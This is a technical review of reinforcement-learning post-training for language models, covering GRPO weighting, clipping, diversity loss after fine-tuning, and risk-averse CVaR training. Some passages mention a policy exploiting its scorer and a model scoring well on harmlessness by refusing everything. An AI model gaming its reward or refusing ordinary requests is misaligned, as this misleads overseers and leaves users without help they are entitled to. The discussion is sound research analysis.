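These gains don't all come from greater variety. On AIME 2024, UP raised the best average accuracy reached during training by 3.4 points, but raised the best chance of at least one correct answer in 32 by only 1.3 points. It mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. UEC-RL draws extra answers for hard prompts, so some of its advantage may come from the additional sampling.

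EXPO shows the opposite pattern to UP, raising pass@32 by 2.7 points and accuracy by 1.2 on Qwen3-8B-Base. Its largest gain was on AIME 2025, where pass@32 rose from 63.3% to 76.7%, or four more problems out of 30. Changing only the choice of questions raised average pass@32 by 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 for changing only the KL penalty. The adjusted penalty was weaker than the baseline's at every level of accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether adapting it was better than just lowering it.

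Another approach rewards uncertainty at particular tokens. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*Reasoning with Exploration*, 2025) found higher entropy in sentences that differed most from the starting model's usual output. They add an entropy bonus to each token's advantage. The bonus is at most half the advantage's size, so it can never turn a penalty into a reward. They report higher accuracy and larger gains in pass@k.

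### How GRPO weighs easy and hard prompts

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a separate effect. With pass/fail rewards, if the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, dividing by it multiplies the prompt's ordinary gradient by

1 / √(p(1 − p)).

This weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore count for more than they would under expected reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training.

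*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases training towards certain questions for no good reason. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the group mean but skips this division. It also drops GRPO's division by answer length, because dividing by length penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

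The bias towards hard prompts is smaller in practice than the formula suggests. With 16 answers per prompt, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time usually produces only failures, so there is no gradient. Averaged over all groups, it gets about twice the weight of a problem solved half the time, instead of five times. DAPO discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this pushes training towards problems of medium difficulty.

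Evidence on removing the division is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.06 in how faithfully Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expressed its uncertainty, on a measure where earlier methods scored about 0.67. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, Dr. GRPO averaged 57.1% on five mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 55.8%. But Dr. GRPO led on only one test, by ten points, and was slightly behind on the other four.

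Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't amount to risk aversion either. A risk-averse entropic value gives more weight to nearly solved prompts and less to hard ones, whereas GRPO gives more weight to both. In very small groups, though, the division can change which strategy training favours. When two answers have different scores, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap, so training on pairs favours the strategy that wins more often. The gamble beats the steady strategy 70% of the time. Its mirror image, which has rare successes instead of rare failures, wins only 30% of the time, so training moves away from it even though its mean is higher than the steady strategy's. The two gambles have the same variance, so the difference comes from how often they win, and it fades as groups grow.

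### What happens without the limits

Fan and colleagues' experiments also strongly support keeping some limit. When they removed DAPO's upper limit on Qwen3-14B-Base but kept the ordinary ratio w, training was stable for about 80 steps, and then the size of the gradient reached 10¹³. When they used UP's unclipped update for wrong answers as well as correct ones, training broke down within 25 steps.

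Training on wrong answers is more dangerous than training on right ones. Unclipped updates that raise a token's probability weaken as it approaches 1, but those that lower it do not weaken as it approaches 0. Repeated penalties can therefore keep changing the model long after a wrong answer has become rare.

More entropy does not always help. DAPO reports that very long answers full of gibberish and repeated words could raise entropy while training got worse. In one run described in *What Broke & Why*, entropy stayed high without Clip-Cov, but accuracy went up and down. Small steps also limit the damage from a mistaken reward, since a wrong answer that the checker accepts gains only a little probability in one round.

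The right amount of caution seems to depend on the task and the stage of training. In *Hölder Policy Optimisation*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied how much influence the tokens with the largest ratios have on each update. More influence worked best on the difficult AIME 2024 problems, and less worked best on MATH-500. More influence strengthens rare signals but loosens the bound on gradient noise. They therefore start with a high setting and lower it during training, which raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests to 54.9%, an increase of 7.2% relative to GRPO.

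A trainer can avoid clipping by making only one update per batch of answers and then sampling a new batch. This removes clipping's bias against rare tokens, and it slowed entropy collapse in experiments by He and colleagues. It requires more computation, because the model has to generate a new batch of answers for every update.

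## How much variety do models lose in post-training, and what does it cost?

Post-training can remove most of the variety in a model's answers. In the open Olmo 3 models, answers to the same prompt kept only about a third of the starting model's variety. Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage uses no reward, so aversion to variance in reward cannot explain that loss. The same training usually helps people who read a single answer, but losing variety hurts people who want several options or a view that training did not favour. It may also hurt the public, which reads many similar texts.

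### Measuring variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to short stories, and measured variety in four ways:

- Embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of two answers. It is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning and close to 1 if they have almost nothing in common.
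- The effective number of answers, or Vendi score, turns those similarities into a count. If λ stands for the eigenvalues of the 16 × 16 table of similarities, divided by 16, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). It is 1 for 16 identical answers and 16 for answers with no similarity at all.
- The contradiction score comes from a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means that the answers all imply each other, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.
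- Lexical variety is the number of different word sequences, corrected for length.

The measures can give conflicting results, as they did for stories. Olmo 3 has two finished versions, Instruct and Think, and Think reasons at length before answering.

| Measure | Base model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of stories | 6.9 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
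| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Lexical variety | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Post-training made the stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Think's stories still contradicted each other nearly as often as the base model's did.

The effective number reflects how similar the stories are to one another, not how many plots they have. Sixteen stories with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score 2.7, even if no two shared a plot. The fall from 6.9 to 2.6 shows that the stories became much more similar, but not that the model can write only two or three different ones.

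### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO and verifiable rewards. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

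| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety kept at the end | 38% | 34% |

The example answers probably explain much of the difference in the first row. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, and Think's 2.3 million examples came from only two other language models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. But no experiment changed only the number of sources, so the effect could also come partly from retraining a model that had already lost variety.

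DPO then removed more variety from Instruct, which had more left. Both models ended with similar variety, so broader examples affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

The developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the first two stages. The six resulting models, called RL-Zero, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. None of the reinforcement learning used a KL penalty, so the penalty did not cause the losses in the first or last row. It may have contributed to the DPO losses, because DPO has the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF.

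The 93% partly reflects how little RL-Zero training changed the models on these tasks. The RL-Zero models answered 50–61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They did no better than the base model in the story comparisons.

Reward optimization can also greatly reduce variety on the tasks it rewards. On GSM8K, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety, the largest loss from any stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

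Other studies attribute the loss to different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies how often models reuse the same names, cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced answers that all meant the same thing. Results from Olmo 3 show that both accounts can be right. On TruthfulQA, the Instruct model kept 93% of the base model's embedding distance after supervised fine-tuning and 45% after DPO, while the Think model kept only 34% after supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds cases in which a fine-tuned model's answers vary more than the data it should imitate. Whether supervised fine-tuning raises or lowers variety depends on the model and the examples.

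Fortier, Chen and West (2026) conclude in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models probably learn to give similar answers already in pretraining. They found that fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify this convergence but not introduce it, and that a prompt alone could make a base model's answers converge in the same way.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Losing variety does no harm when it only means fewer kinds of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, for six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The share was 57–64% in mathematics. On the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval, it was 38% and under 10%, respectively.

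Text embeddings can miss differences between programs, so the figures for code are less certain. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' structure instead, Think's correct solutions to HumanEval still looked alike.

Sampling more than once helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. With 16 answers per question on GSM8K, voting improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%. Think was still well ahead of the base model, because its single answers were already right 93% of the time. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but within 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

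These comparisons depend on text similarity, which cannot settle whether two solutions are really different. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the problem with ModeBench, a set of tasks on which a program identifies each solution as well as checking it. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, which usually has several valid answers. Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

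1 − Σ q²,

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. It is 0 if the model always gives the same solution, and 1 − 1/m if it divides its correct answers evenly among m solutions.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five kinds of task with three RLVR methods. The measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the Python tasks, the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. This agrees with the theory that training for expected reward does nothing to preserve a second correct solution. It doesn't contradict the RL-Zero result, because Karouzos and colleagues averaged over 15 tasks, most of them unlike the ones that training rewarded.

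Leading models repeat themselves even more. On the three easier levels of ModeBench, seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99% of questions correctly, but two correct answers differed just 23% of the time. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the most varied one gave correct answers that differed 57% of the time, but it answered only 27% of questions correctly. These results don't show which stage of training reduced the leading models' variety, because nobody outside the companies can compare those models with their earlier checkpoints.

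### Raters prefer familiar text

People who rate answers may cause some of the loss themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text, and they model the learned reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y).

The second term is higher for answers that the reference model finds more probable. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

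π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

With unbiased raters, two equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If α is positive, the exponent on that ratio is greater than 1, so the more common answer gains. When α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1. If β is 0.01 and α is still 0.1, the same ratio becomes 2,048 to 1.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

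Those estimates can't be put directly into the formula above, because they use the average log probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of 0.0057 for the whole answer. If the reward keeps the same scale, a ratio of 2 to 1 then becomes about 3 to 1 at β = 0.01, a moderate shift. Some of the shift may be deserved, since correctness is only one part of quality and probable text may be clearer. The bias still matters for creative work, where many answers are about equally good and a small preference for the familiar can decide between them.

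### Do all models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* provides the best-known evidence of repetition in open-ended answers. In its main comparison, 25 models each answered 100 real user requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

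*Artificial Hivemind* used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* objects that any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. It instead uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence against the new baseline, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

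Labeling the ideas in each answer avoids the problem with embeddings. When 15 newer models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for it. Neither study measured how often people would choose a river, so the evidence doesn't show that models are less varied than people. The studies also didn't compare the models with their base versions, so they provide little evidence of how much post-training contributed.

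### More good answers to choose from

In most of the evidence so far, a loss of variety counts as a loss to the user. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only differences among answers that are good enough to use, since random text is extremely diverse but useless. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 10 run and all 10 do different things. After preference tuning, 28 run and do 20 different things. The working programs now include duplicates, but the user has twice as many different ones to choose from.

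This pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Among programs that ran, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning. But so many more of their programs ran that they produced more distinct working programs overall. The standard for a working program was low, since the program only had to return something without an error.

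The result for creative writing depends on how the score combines quality and variety. A language model judged how good two stories were and how much they differed, and the final score multiplied the two judgments. Preference-tuned models scored 2.4 standard deviations lower than fine-tuned ones on variety alone, but 1.5 higher on the combined score. A reader who would give up some originality for better prose may prefer the combined score, while an editor who can improve weak prose but needs a new idea may care more about variety alone.

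Shypula et al. and Karouzos et al. agree that preference tuning makes good answers more common but also more alike. In the programming tasks, the increase in good answers was larger than the loss of variety among them.

### Who bears the cost?

A person who asks for only one story gets a better one after post-training. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, chose stories from Think and Instruct over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The loss of variety doesn't affect this person, who never sees the other 15 stories.

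A model that gives only the usual answer is a problem for readers who need a different one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions on which reasonable people disagree. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family life, which the training had not covered.

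With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly asked to. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. In most failures the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and few failures were due to refusal. A short round of training on only that recognition task restored much of the lost ability and left most of the default preference in place, so a developer can choose a default without giving up the alternatives. The training that caused the loss was deliberately one-sided, and ordinary post-training mixes many goals, so deployed models have probably lost less.

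The loss of variety harms users who want several options more directly. In eight attempts at a hard network-colouring problem, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of 1.16 different colourings, all correct. This matters to someone who wants to compare solutions on grounds that the checker ignores, such as cost or taste, though not to someone who needs only one valid colouring.

Less varied answers can leave the public worse off even when they benefit each individual user. If a thousand people asked those 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 800 would get a river, and each might be happy with it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. Shypula and colleagues cite a study by Padmakumar and He in which essays written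 with an RLHF-trained model were less varied than essays written with a base model. That comparison connects the effect to post-training, not just to AI use. Each user sees only their own text, so no single user has a reason to correct the loss of variety.

### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 91% and 9%. A higher temperature also makes bad tokens more likely, so the text can become incoherent. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, which lowers the 1% token to 0.05%. Users with higher settings would therefore see more variety than the researchers measured.

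*Artificial Hivemind* tested a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which limits incoherence by removing tokens much less likely than the top choice. Even so, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. On ModeBench, higher temperatures revealed more solutions but sometimes reduced accuracy. Sampling more answers helped little, and after 512 attempts at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol had found between one and four solutions on average, out of several hundred. Combining answers from two models worked better than using either one alone, because different models produce different solutions.

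Changing the prompt is more promising. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers at once, each with its probability. They argue that a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke, but that the typical reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied list. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6–2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts and recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. Human ratings also improved, and more capable models gained more. Very long lists lowered quality, so the method works best with a handful of answers per request.

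That result conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' claim that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem. They tested only one such change, stopping Think from reasoning before it answered. This lowered accuracy by 8 to 32 points on tasks with checkable answers and did not restore variety. A different prompt can evidently produce answers that this test did not.

It is less clear how many new ideas a prompt adds. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid what most models would write. All five increased the spread of the answers' embeddings. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the most effective rewordings reduced the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance,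 and the share of answers that the language model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

Developers can also change the training. d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally, however rarely the model produced them. At three model sizes, this raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds and increased the variety of correct solutions. The method needs a program that can tell different solutions apart.

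*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method for training models to give more varied answers to open-ended requests. The model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, and an answer earns a bonus for differing from the other five only if its quality passes a threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the starting model gave 18. Without a role number in the prompt, the trained model gives a single ordinary answer, so a user who wants one good reply doesn't have to accept an unusual one.

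## What does training against the worst answers gain and lose?

Training against the worst answers markedly improved those answers in experiments with small language models. Any loss is harder to establish. In one study the average score also rose, and in another the figures for the only apparent loss contradict each other. Neither study measured whether models trained this way became less useful on ordinary requests.

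### Training on the lowest scores in each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, to RLHF. They wanted a model that stays civil when the prompt is hostile. Each round of their training works as follows:

- The trainer draws 128 prompts and samples one answer to each.
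- A fixed reward model scores the answers.
- The trainer keeps only the answers with the lowest scores.
- PPO updates the policy on those answers, with the usual KL penalty.

The experiments tested the method on three tasks in which the model continues a piece of text. In one, it sees the opening of a film review and earns reward for a positive continuation. The other two reward non-toxic continuations of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and of passages from the web. The main model was a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 that had already been fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic examples.

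Because each prompt gets only one answer, the selection compares answers to different prompts. Suppose half the prompts are hostile and their answers score between −2 and 0, while answers to the friendly half usually score 3 and occasionally 1. At α = 0.4, every selected answer comes from a hostile prompt. The occasional 1 on a friendly prompt is never selected, so training does nothing to make those answers more reliable. The method mostly shifts training towards hard prompts, and it discourages variance within a prompt only when a failure there is among the worst in the whole batch.

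The update also differs from the exact CVaR gradient, which never makes an answer in the tail more likely. PPO shifts the advantages of the selected answers so that they average zero. This makes the better of these answers more likely, so the policy can learn from the least bad response to a hostile prompt.

### Why training begins with all the answers

Training only on a model's worst attempts can miss its good ones, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues (2022) called blindness to success. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, or about six in a batch of 128, then the worst 40% of the batch is 52 attempts, all of them failures.

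Greenberg and colleagues address this by starting risk-neutral, at α = 1, and lowering α gradually. With pass/fail rewards, training keeps a signal as long as α stays above the failure rate, so accuracy has to rise faster than α falls. The researchers also sample difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur, which supplies more bad outcomes to learn from.

Chaudhary and colleagues adopt the schedule. For film reviews, they use the whole batch for the first 30 of 194 rounds, then shrink the share they keep at a constant rate until it reaches 40% at round 185. Only about the last ten rounds use this target level, and about 73% of the sampled answers over the whole run contribute to an update. The training is therefore much closer to ordinary RLHF than it would be with α = 0.4 throughout.

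### Better tails and higher averages

GPT-2's continuations of the most negative film-review openings scored −1.16 on average with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with the risk-averse version. The standard deviations across three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, respectively. On the most toxic Wikipedia comments, the average score rose from 1.69 to 2.06, with much smaller standard deviations.

Two comparisons also report the average over all prompts. Each figure comes from a single run. GPT-J is a model with 6 billion parameters.

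| Measure | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (GPT-J), hardest prompts | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Film reviews (GPT-J), all prompts | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Web text (GPT-2), hardest prompts | 2.44 | 2.83 |
| Web text (GPT-2), all prompts | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Tail training may still lower the average reward in other cases, despite the higher averages here. Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward possible at a given distance from the reference model, so the risk-averse runs could score higher only if the ordinary runs stopped short of that optimum or the risk-averse runs moved further from the reference model. Both are plausible. Hard prompts had the most room for improvement, so extra practice on them could raise the average faster. The software that adjusts the KL penalty also measured distance from the reference model only on the selected answers, so the two kinds of run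 may have ended at different distances.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text, rose slightly, by 4–7% on positive or non-toxic human text. When Chaudhary and colleagues made training on film reviews more cautious by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6, but the average reward also rose, from 1.57 to 1.76.

Perplexity on human text is a poor guide to what the model itself writes. One review began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continued it by calling the acting fantastic. The sentiment classifier gave this a good score, although the review contradicts itself. The models used about as many distinct words and phrases as before, but that doesn't measure whether repeated answers to one prompt express the same ideas.

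### What a cautious policy gives up

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train a separate policy at each of several risk levels, then sampled 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the scores of the worst ones. Their main model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Higher is better on all three scores. The film score is a classifier's probability that the review is positive, the toxicity score is the negative of the probability that the text is toxic, and the harmlessness score comes from a model that rates the harm in answers to dangerous requests.

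| Task | Trained at | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews | α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Harmlessness | α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Toxicity | α = 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.098 | −0.092 | −0.086 |
| Toxicity | α = 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.191 | −0.121 | −0.094 |

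On the film reviews, the cautious policy gains 0.37 on the worst 20% of answers and loses 0.10 on the worst 80%, which fits the expected trade-off. The gain is probably real, but the loss could easily be chance. The standard deviation across five training runs was about 0.25 for both policies, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.16 if the runs were independent.

The film figures also can't all be right. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the worst 40% of answers average 0.49, the worst 80% can average at most 0.745, but the reported figure is 0.89. If 0.49 is correct, the cautious policy is ahead on the worst 80% too, and caution caused no measured loss. If 0.89 is correct, the worst 20% must average at least 0.56, which shrinks the cautious policy's lead there from 0.37 to 0.10 or less.

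On harmlessness, the cautious policy leads in every column, but its lead shrinks from 2.91 points to 0.40 because its better answers score lower than those of the policy trained at α = 0.9. Subtracting one column from the next shows that the answers between the 60% and 80% marks average less than 10 for the cautious policy and about 12.3 for the other. The α = 0.9 policy could therefore have a higher average over all answers, although the study doesn't report that average. This may matter little for safety, because an answer that is already harmless gains little from a higher score.

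The more important limitation is that a model could do well on the harmlessness task by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but they don't measure either effect. They also checked the safety scores with a separate language model as judge. This makes it less likely that the policies merely exploited the original scorer, but it doesn't show whether the answers were useful.

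The reported results for larger models, Pythia-2.8B on all three tasks and Llama-3.1-8B on harmlessness, show the same pattern but add little independent support. For the untrained model, the prompted model and the policies with a fixed α, all 84 Pythia-2.8B scores equal the Pythia-70M scores plus a constant for each task: 0.05 on harmlessness, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. Scores from separately trained models would not normally differ by such exact constants. The corresponding Llama scores are all 0.11 to 0.13 above those of Pythia-70M.

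### Changing the level without retraining

A policy trained at one α must be retrained if the developer wants more or less caution. Distributional reinforcement learning, developed for games and robots, avoids this. An ordinary value network predicts the average reward that follows an action, while a distributional one predicts the whole range of rewards, for instance as quantiles. For the gamble, it would predict 1 at every quantile below 0.3 and 10 above that. For the steady strategy, it would predict 6 at every quantile.

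The decision maker can then choose α when acting, without changing the network. At α = 1 the gamble is worth 7.3, more than the steady strategy, but at α = 0.5 it is worth 4.6, which is less. Liu and colleagues name implicit quantile networks, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, as a representative example.

In tasks with several steps, this shortcut's predictions can be wrong because they assume that later choices follow the policy used in training, and a different α changes those choices. Later work on robot navigation therefore trains the policy on randomly drawn risk levels, which it receives as an input. Choosing by quantiles would also take a lot of computation in a language model, which would need a predicted distribution of final reward for every token it might write next.

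Liu and colleagues bring the idea of a risk level as input to language models. Their policy, π(y | x, α), takes both a prompt and a risk level, and training maximizes the average over prompts and risk levels of

CVaR_α[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x, α) / π_ref(y | x)) ].

The tail here consists of answers to the same prompt, so this objective is averse to unpredictable reward in the strict sense. It also applies CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, so an answer can land in the tail because its reward is low or because training has made it much more likely than it was in the reference model.

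### How the adjustable model learns

Each round, the trainer draws eight prompts and gives each a random α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt at that α. A small second network takes the prompt and α as input and predicts the threshold t that separates the tail from the rest. The trainer then updates the policy to reduce shortfalls below t, and updates the threshold network.

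Each answer above t raises t by one unit, and each answer below t lowers it by 1/α − 1 units. At α = 0.2, t falls by four units for each answer below it, so the updates balance when one answer in five is below t, which puts t at the 20% quantile. Because the same network is used for all prompts, a threshold doesn't depend only on the few lowest answers in a single group, which would be about three of 32 answers at α = 0.1.

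Liu and colleagues compared three ways of telling the model which α to use. One adds a sentence to the prompt that states α and explains what it means. The other two change the model's weights:

W(α) = W_ref + m₁(α)ΔW₁ + … + m₅(α)ΔW₅.

Training keeps the original weights W_ref fixed and fits five small corrections ΔW, along with a function that turns α into mixing proportions m, which sum to 1. The corrections apply either to the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, or to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Both versions worked better than the sentence in the prompt. The attention version worked slightly better than the last-layer version, added 1% to the number of parameters and took about 8% longer to train than a policy with a fixed α.

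The model responded to α as intended. Raising the input α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the harmlessness score of the worst 20% of answers from 8.55 to 6.12. The model also handled levels of α it had not trained on. At 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, its harmlessness scores were within 0.04 points of those from policies trained separately for each level, and its film review scores were within 0.03.

A proof in the paper bounds the extra error at such in-between levels by 2Lh, where h is the largest gap between neighbouring training levels and L limits how fast results can change with α. The bound on L is inversely proportional to the smallest α in the range, so the guarantee weakens as caution becomes more extreme.

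### Is adjustability worth having?

On two of the three tasks, a single cautious policy did almost as well as the adjustable model. The table compares them at each level, with the adjustable model set to match the tail being measured.

| Task | Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Adjustable | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Harmlessness | Fixed, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
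| Film reviews | Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | Fixed, α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The differences in harmlessness are well below the standard deviations of about 0.2, and the differences in toxicity are at most 0.003. The benefit is sizable only for film reviews at the higher levels, where results also vary widely between runs. On this evidence, a developer who only wants to avoid harm would have little reason to adjust α. The case for adjusting it depends on losses in usefulness or variety that the study didn't measure.

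Mixing two finished policies avoids the need to train an adjustable one, but it worked less well. Averaging two policies' logits, the raw scores they give each option, amounts to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose a cautious policy refuses 98% of the time, a bold one complies fully 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced, partial answer 1% of the time. An equal mixture would give the balanced answer only about 5% of the time, even if that is the best response at a moderate risk level. On harmlessness, the mixtures scored 7.20 on the worst 20% of answers, compared with 8.54 for the adjustable model.

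Developers can also limit the worst answers without training the model. Liu and colleagues describe Prompt Risk Control, a method by Zollo and colleagues that tests candidate prompts and selects those with a low statistical upper bound on a risk measure such as CVaR. The method can only select among behaviours the model already shows.

Developers using any of these methods still have to choose α, and Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for doing so in any field that uses CVaR. People usually follow a regulation or compare several values, and studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Researchers have also estimated α from the sequences of choices people make in behavioural experiments, which might one day help set it for a language model. For high-stakes uses, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a tested range, since anyone who can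 make the model less cautious can misuse that control.

### Penalizing uneven marks within one answer

RVPO, the method from Apple by Montero and colleagues, applies risk aversion to the criteria used to mark a single answer. Each medical question comes with between 5 and 17 criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. The trainer standardizes the marks for each criterion across 16 answers to the same question, then combines an answer's standardized marks z_j with a soft minimum:

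−(1/k) log( average over j of exp(−k z_j) ).

The soft minimum is the entropic value with ρ = −k, taken over criteria instead of answers. A small k acts like a variance penalty, and a large k acts like using the lowest mark alone. An answer with marks of 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 has the same mean as one with three marks of 0.5, but at k = 2 the first has a soft minimum of −0.95 and the second has one of 0.5.

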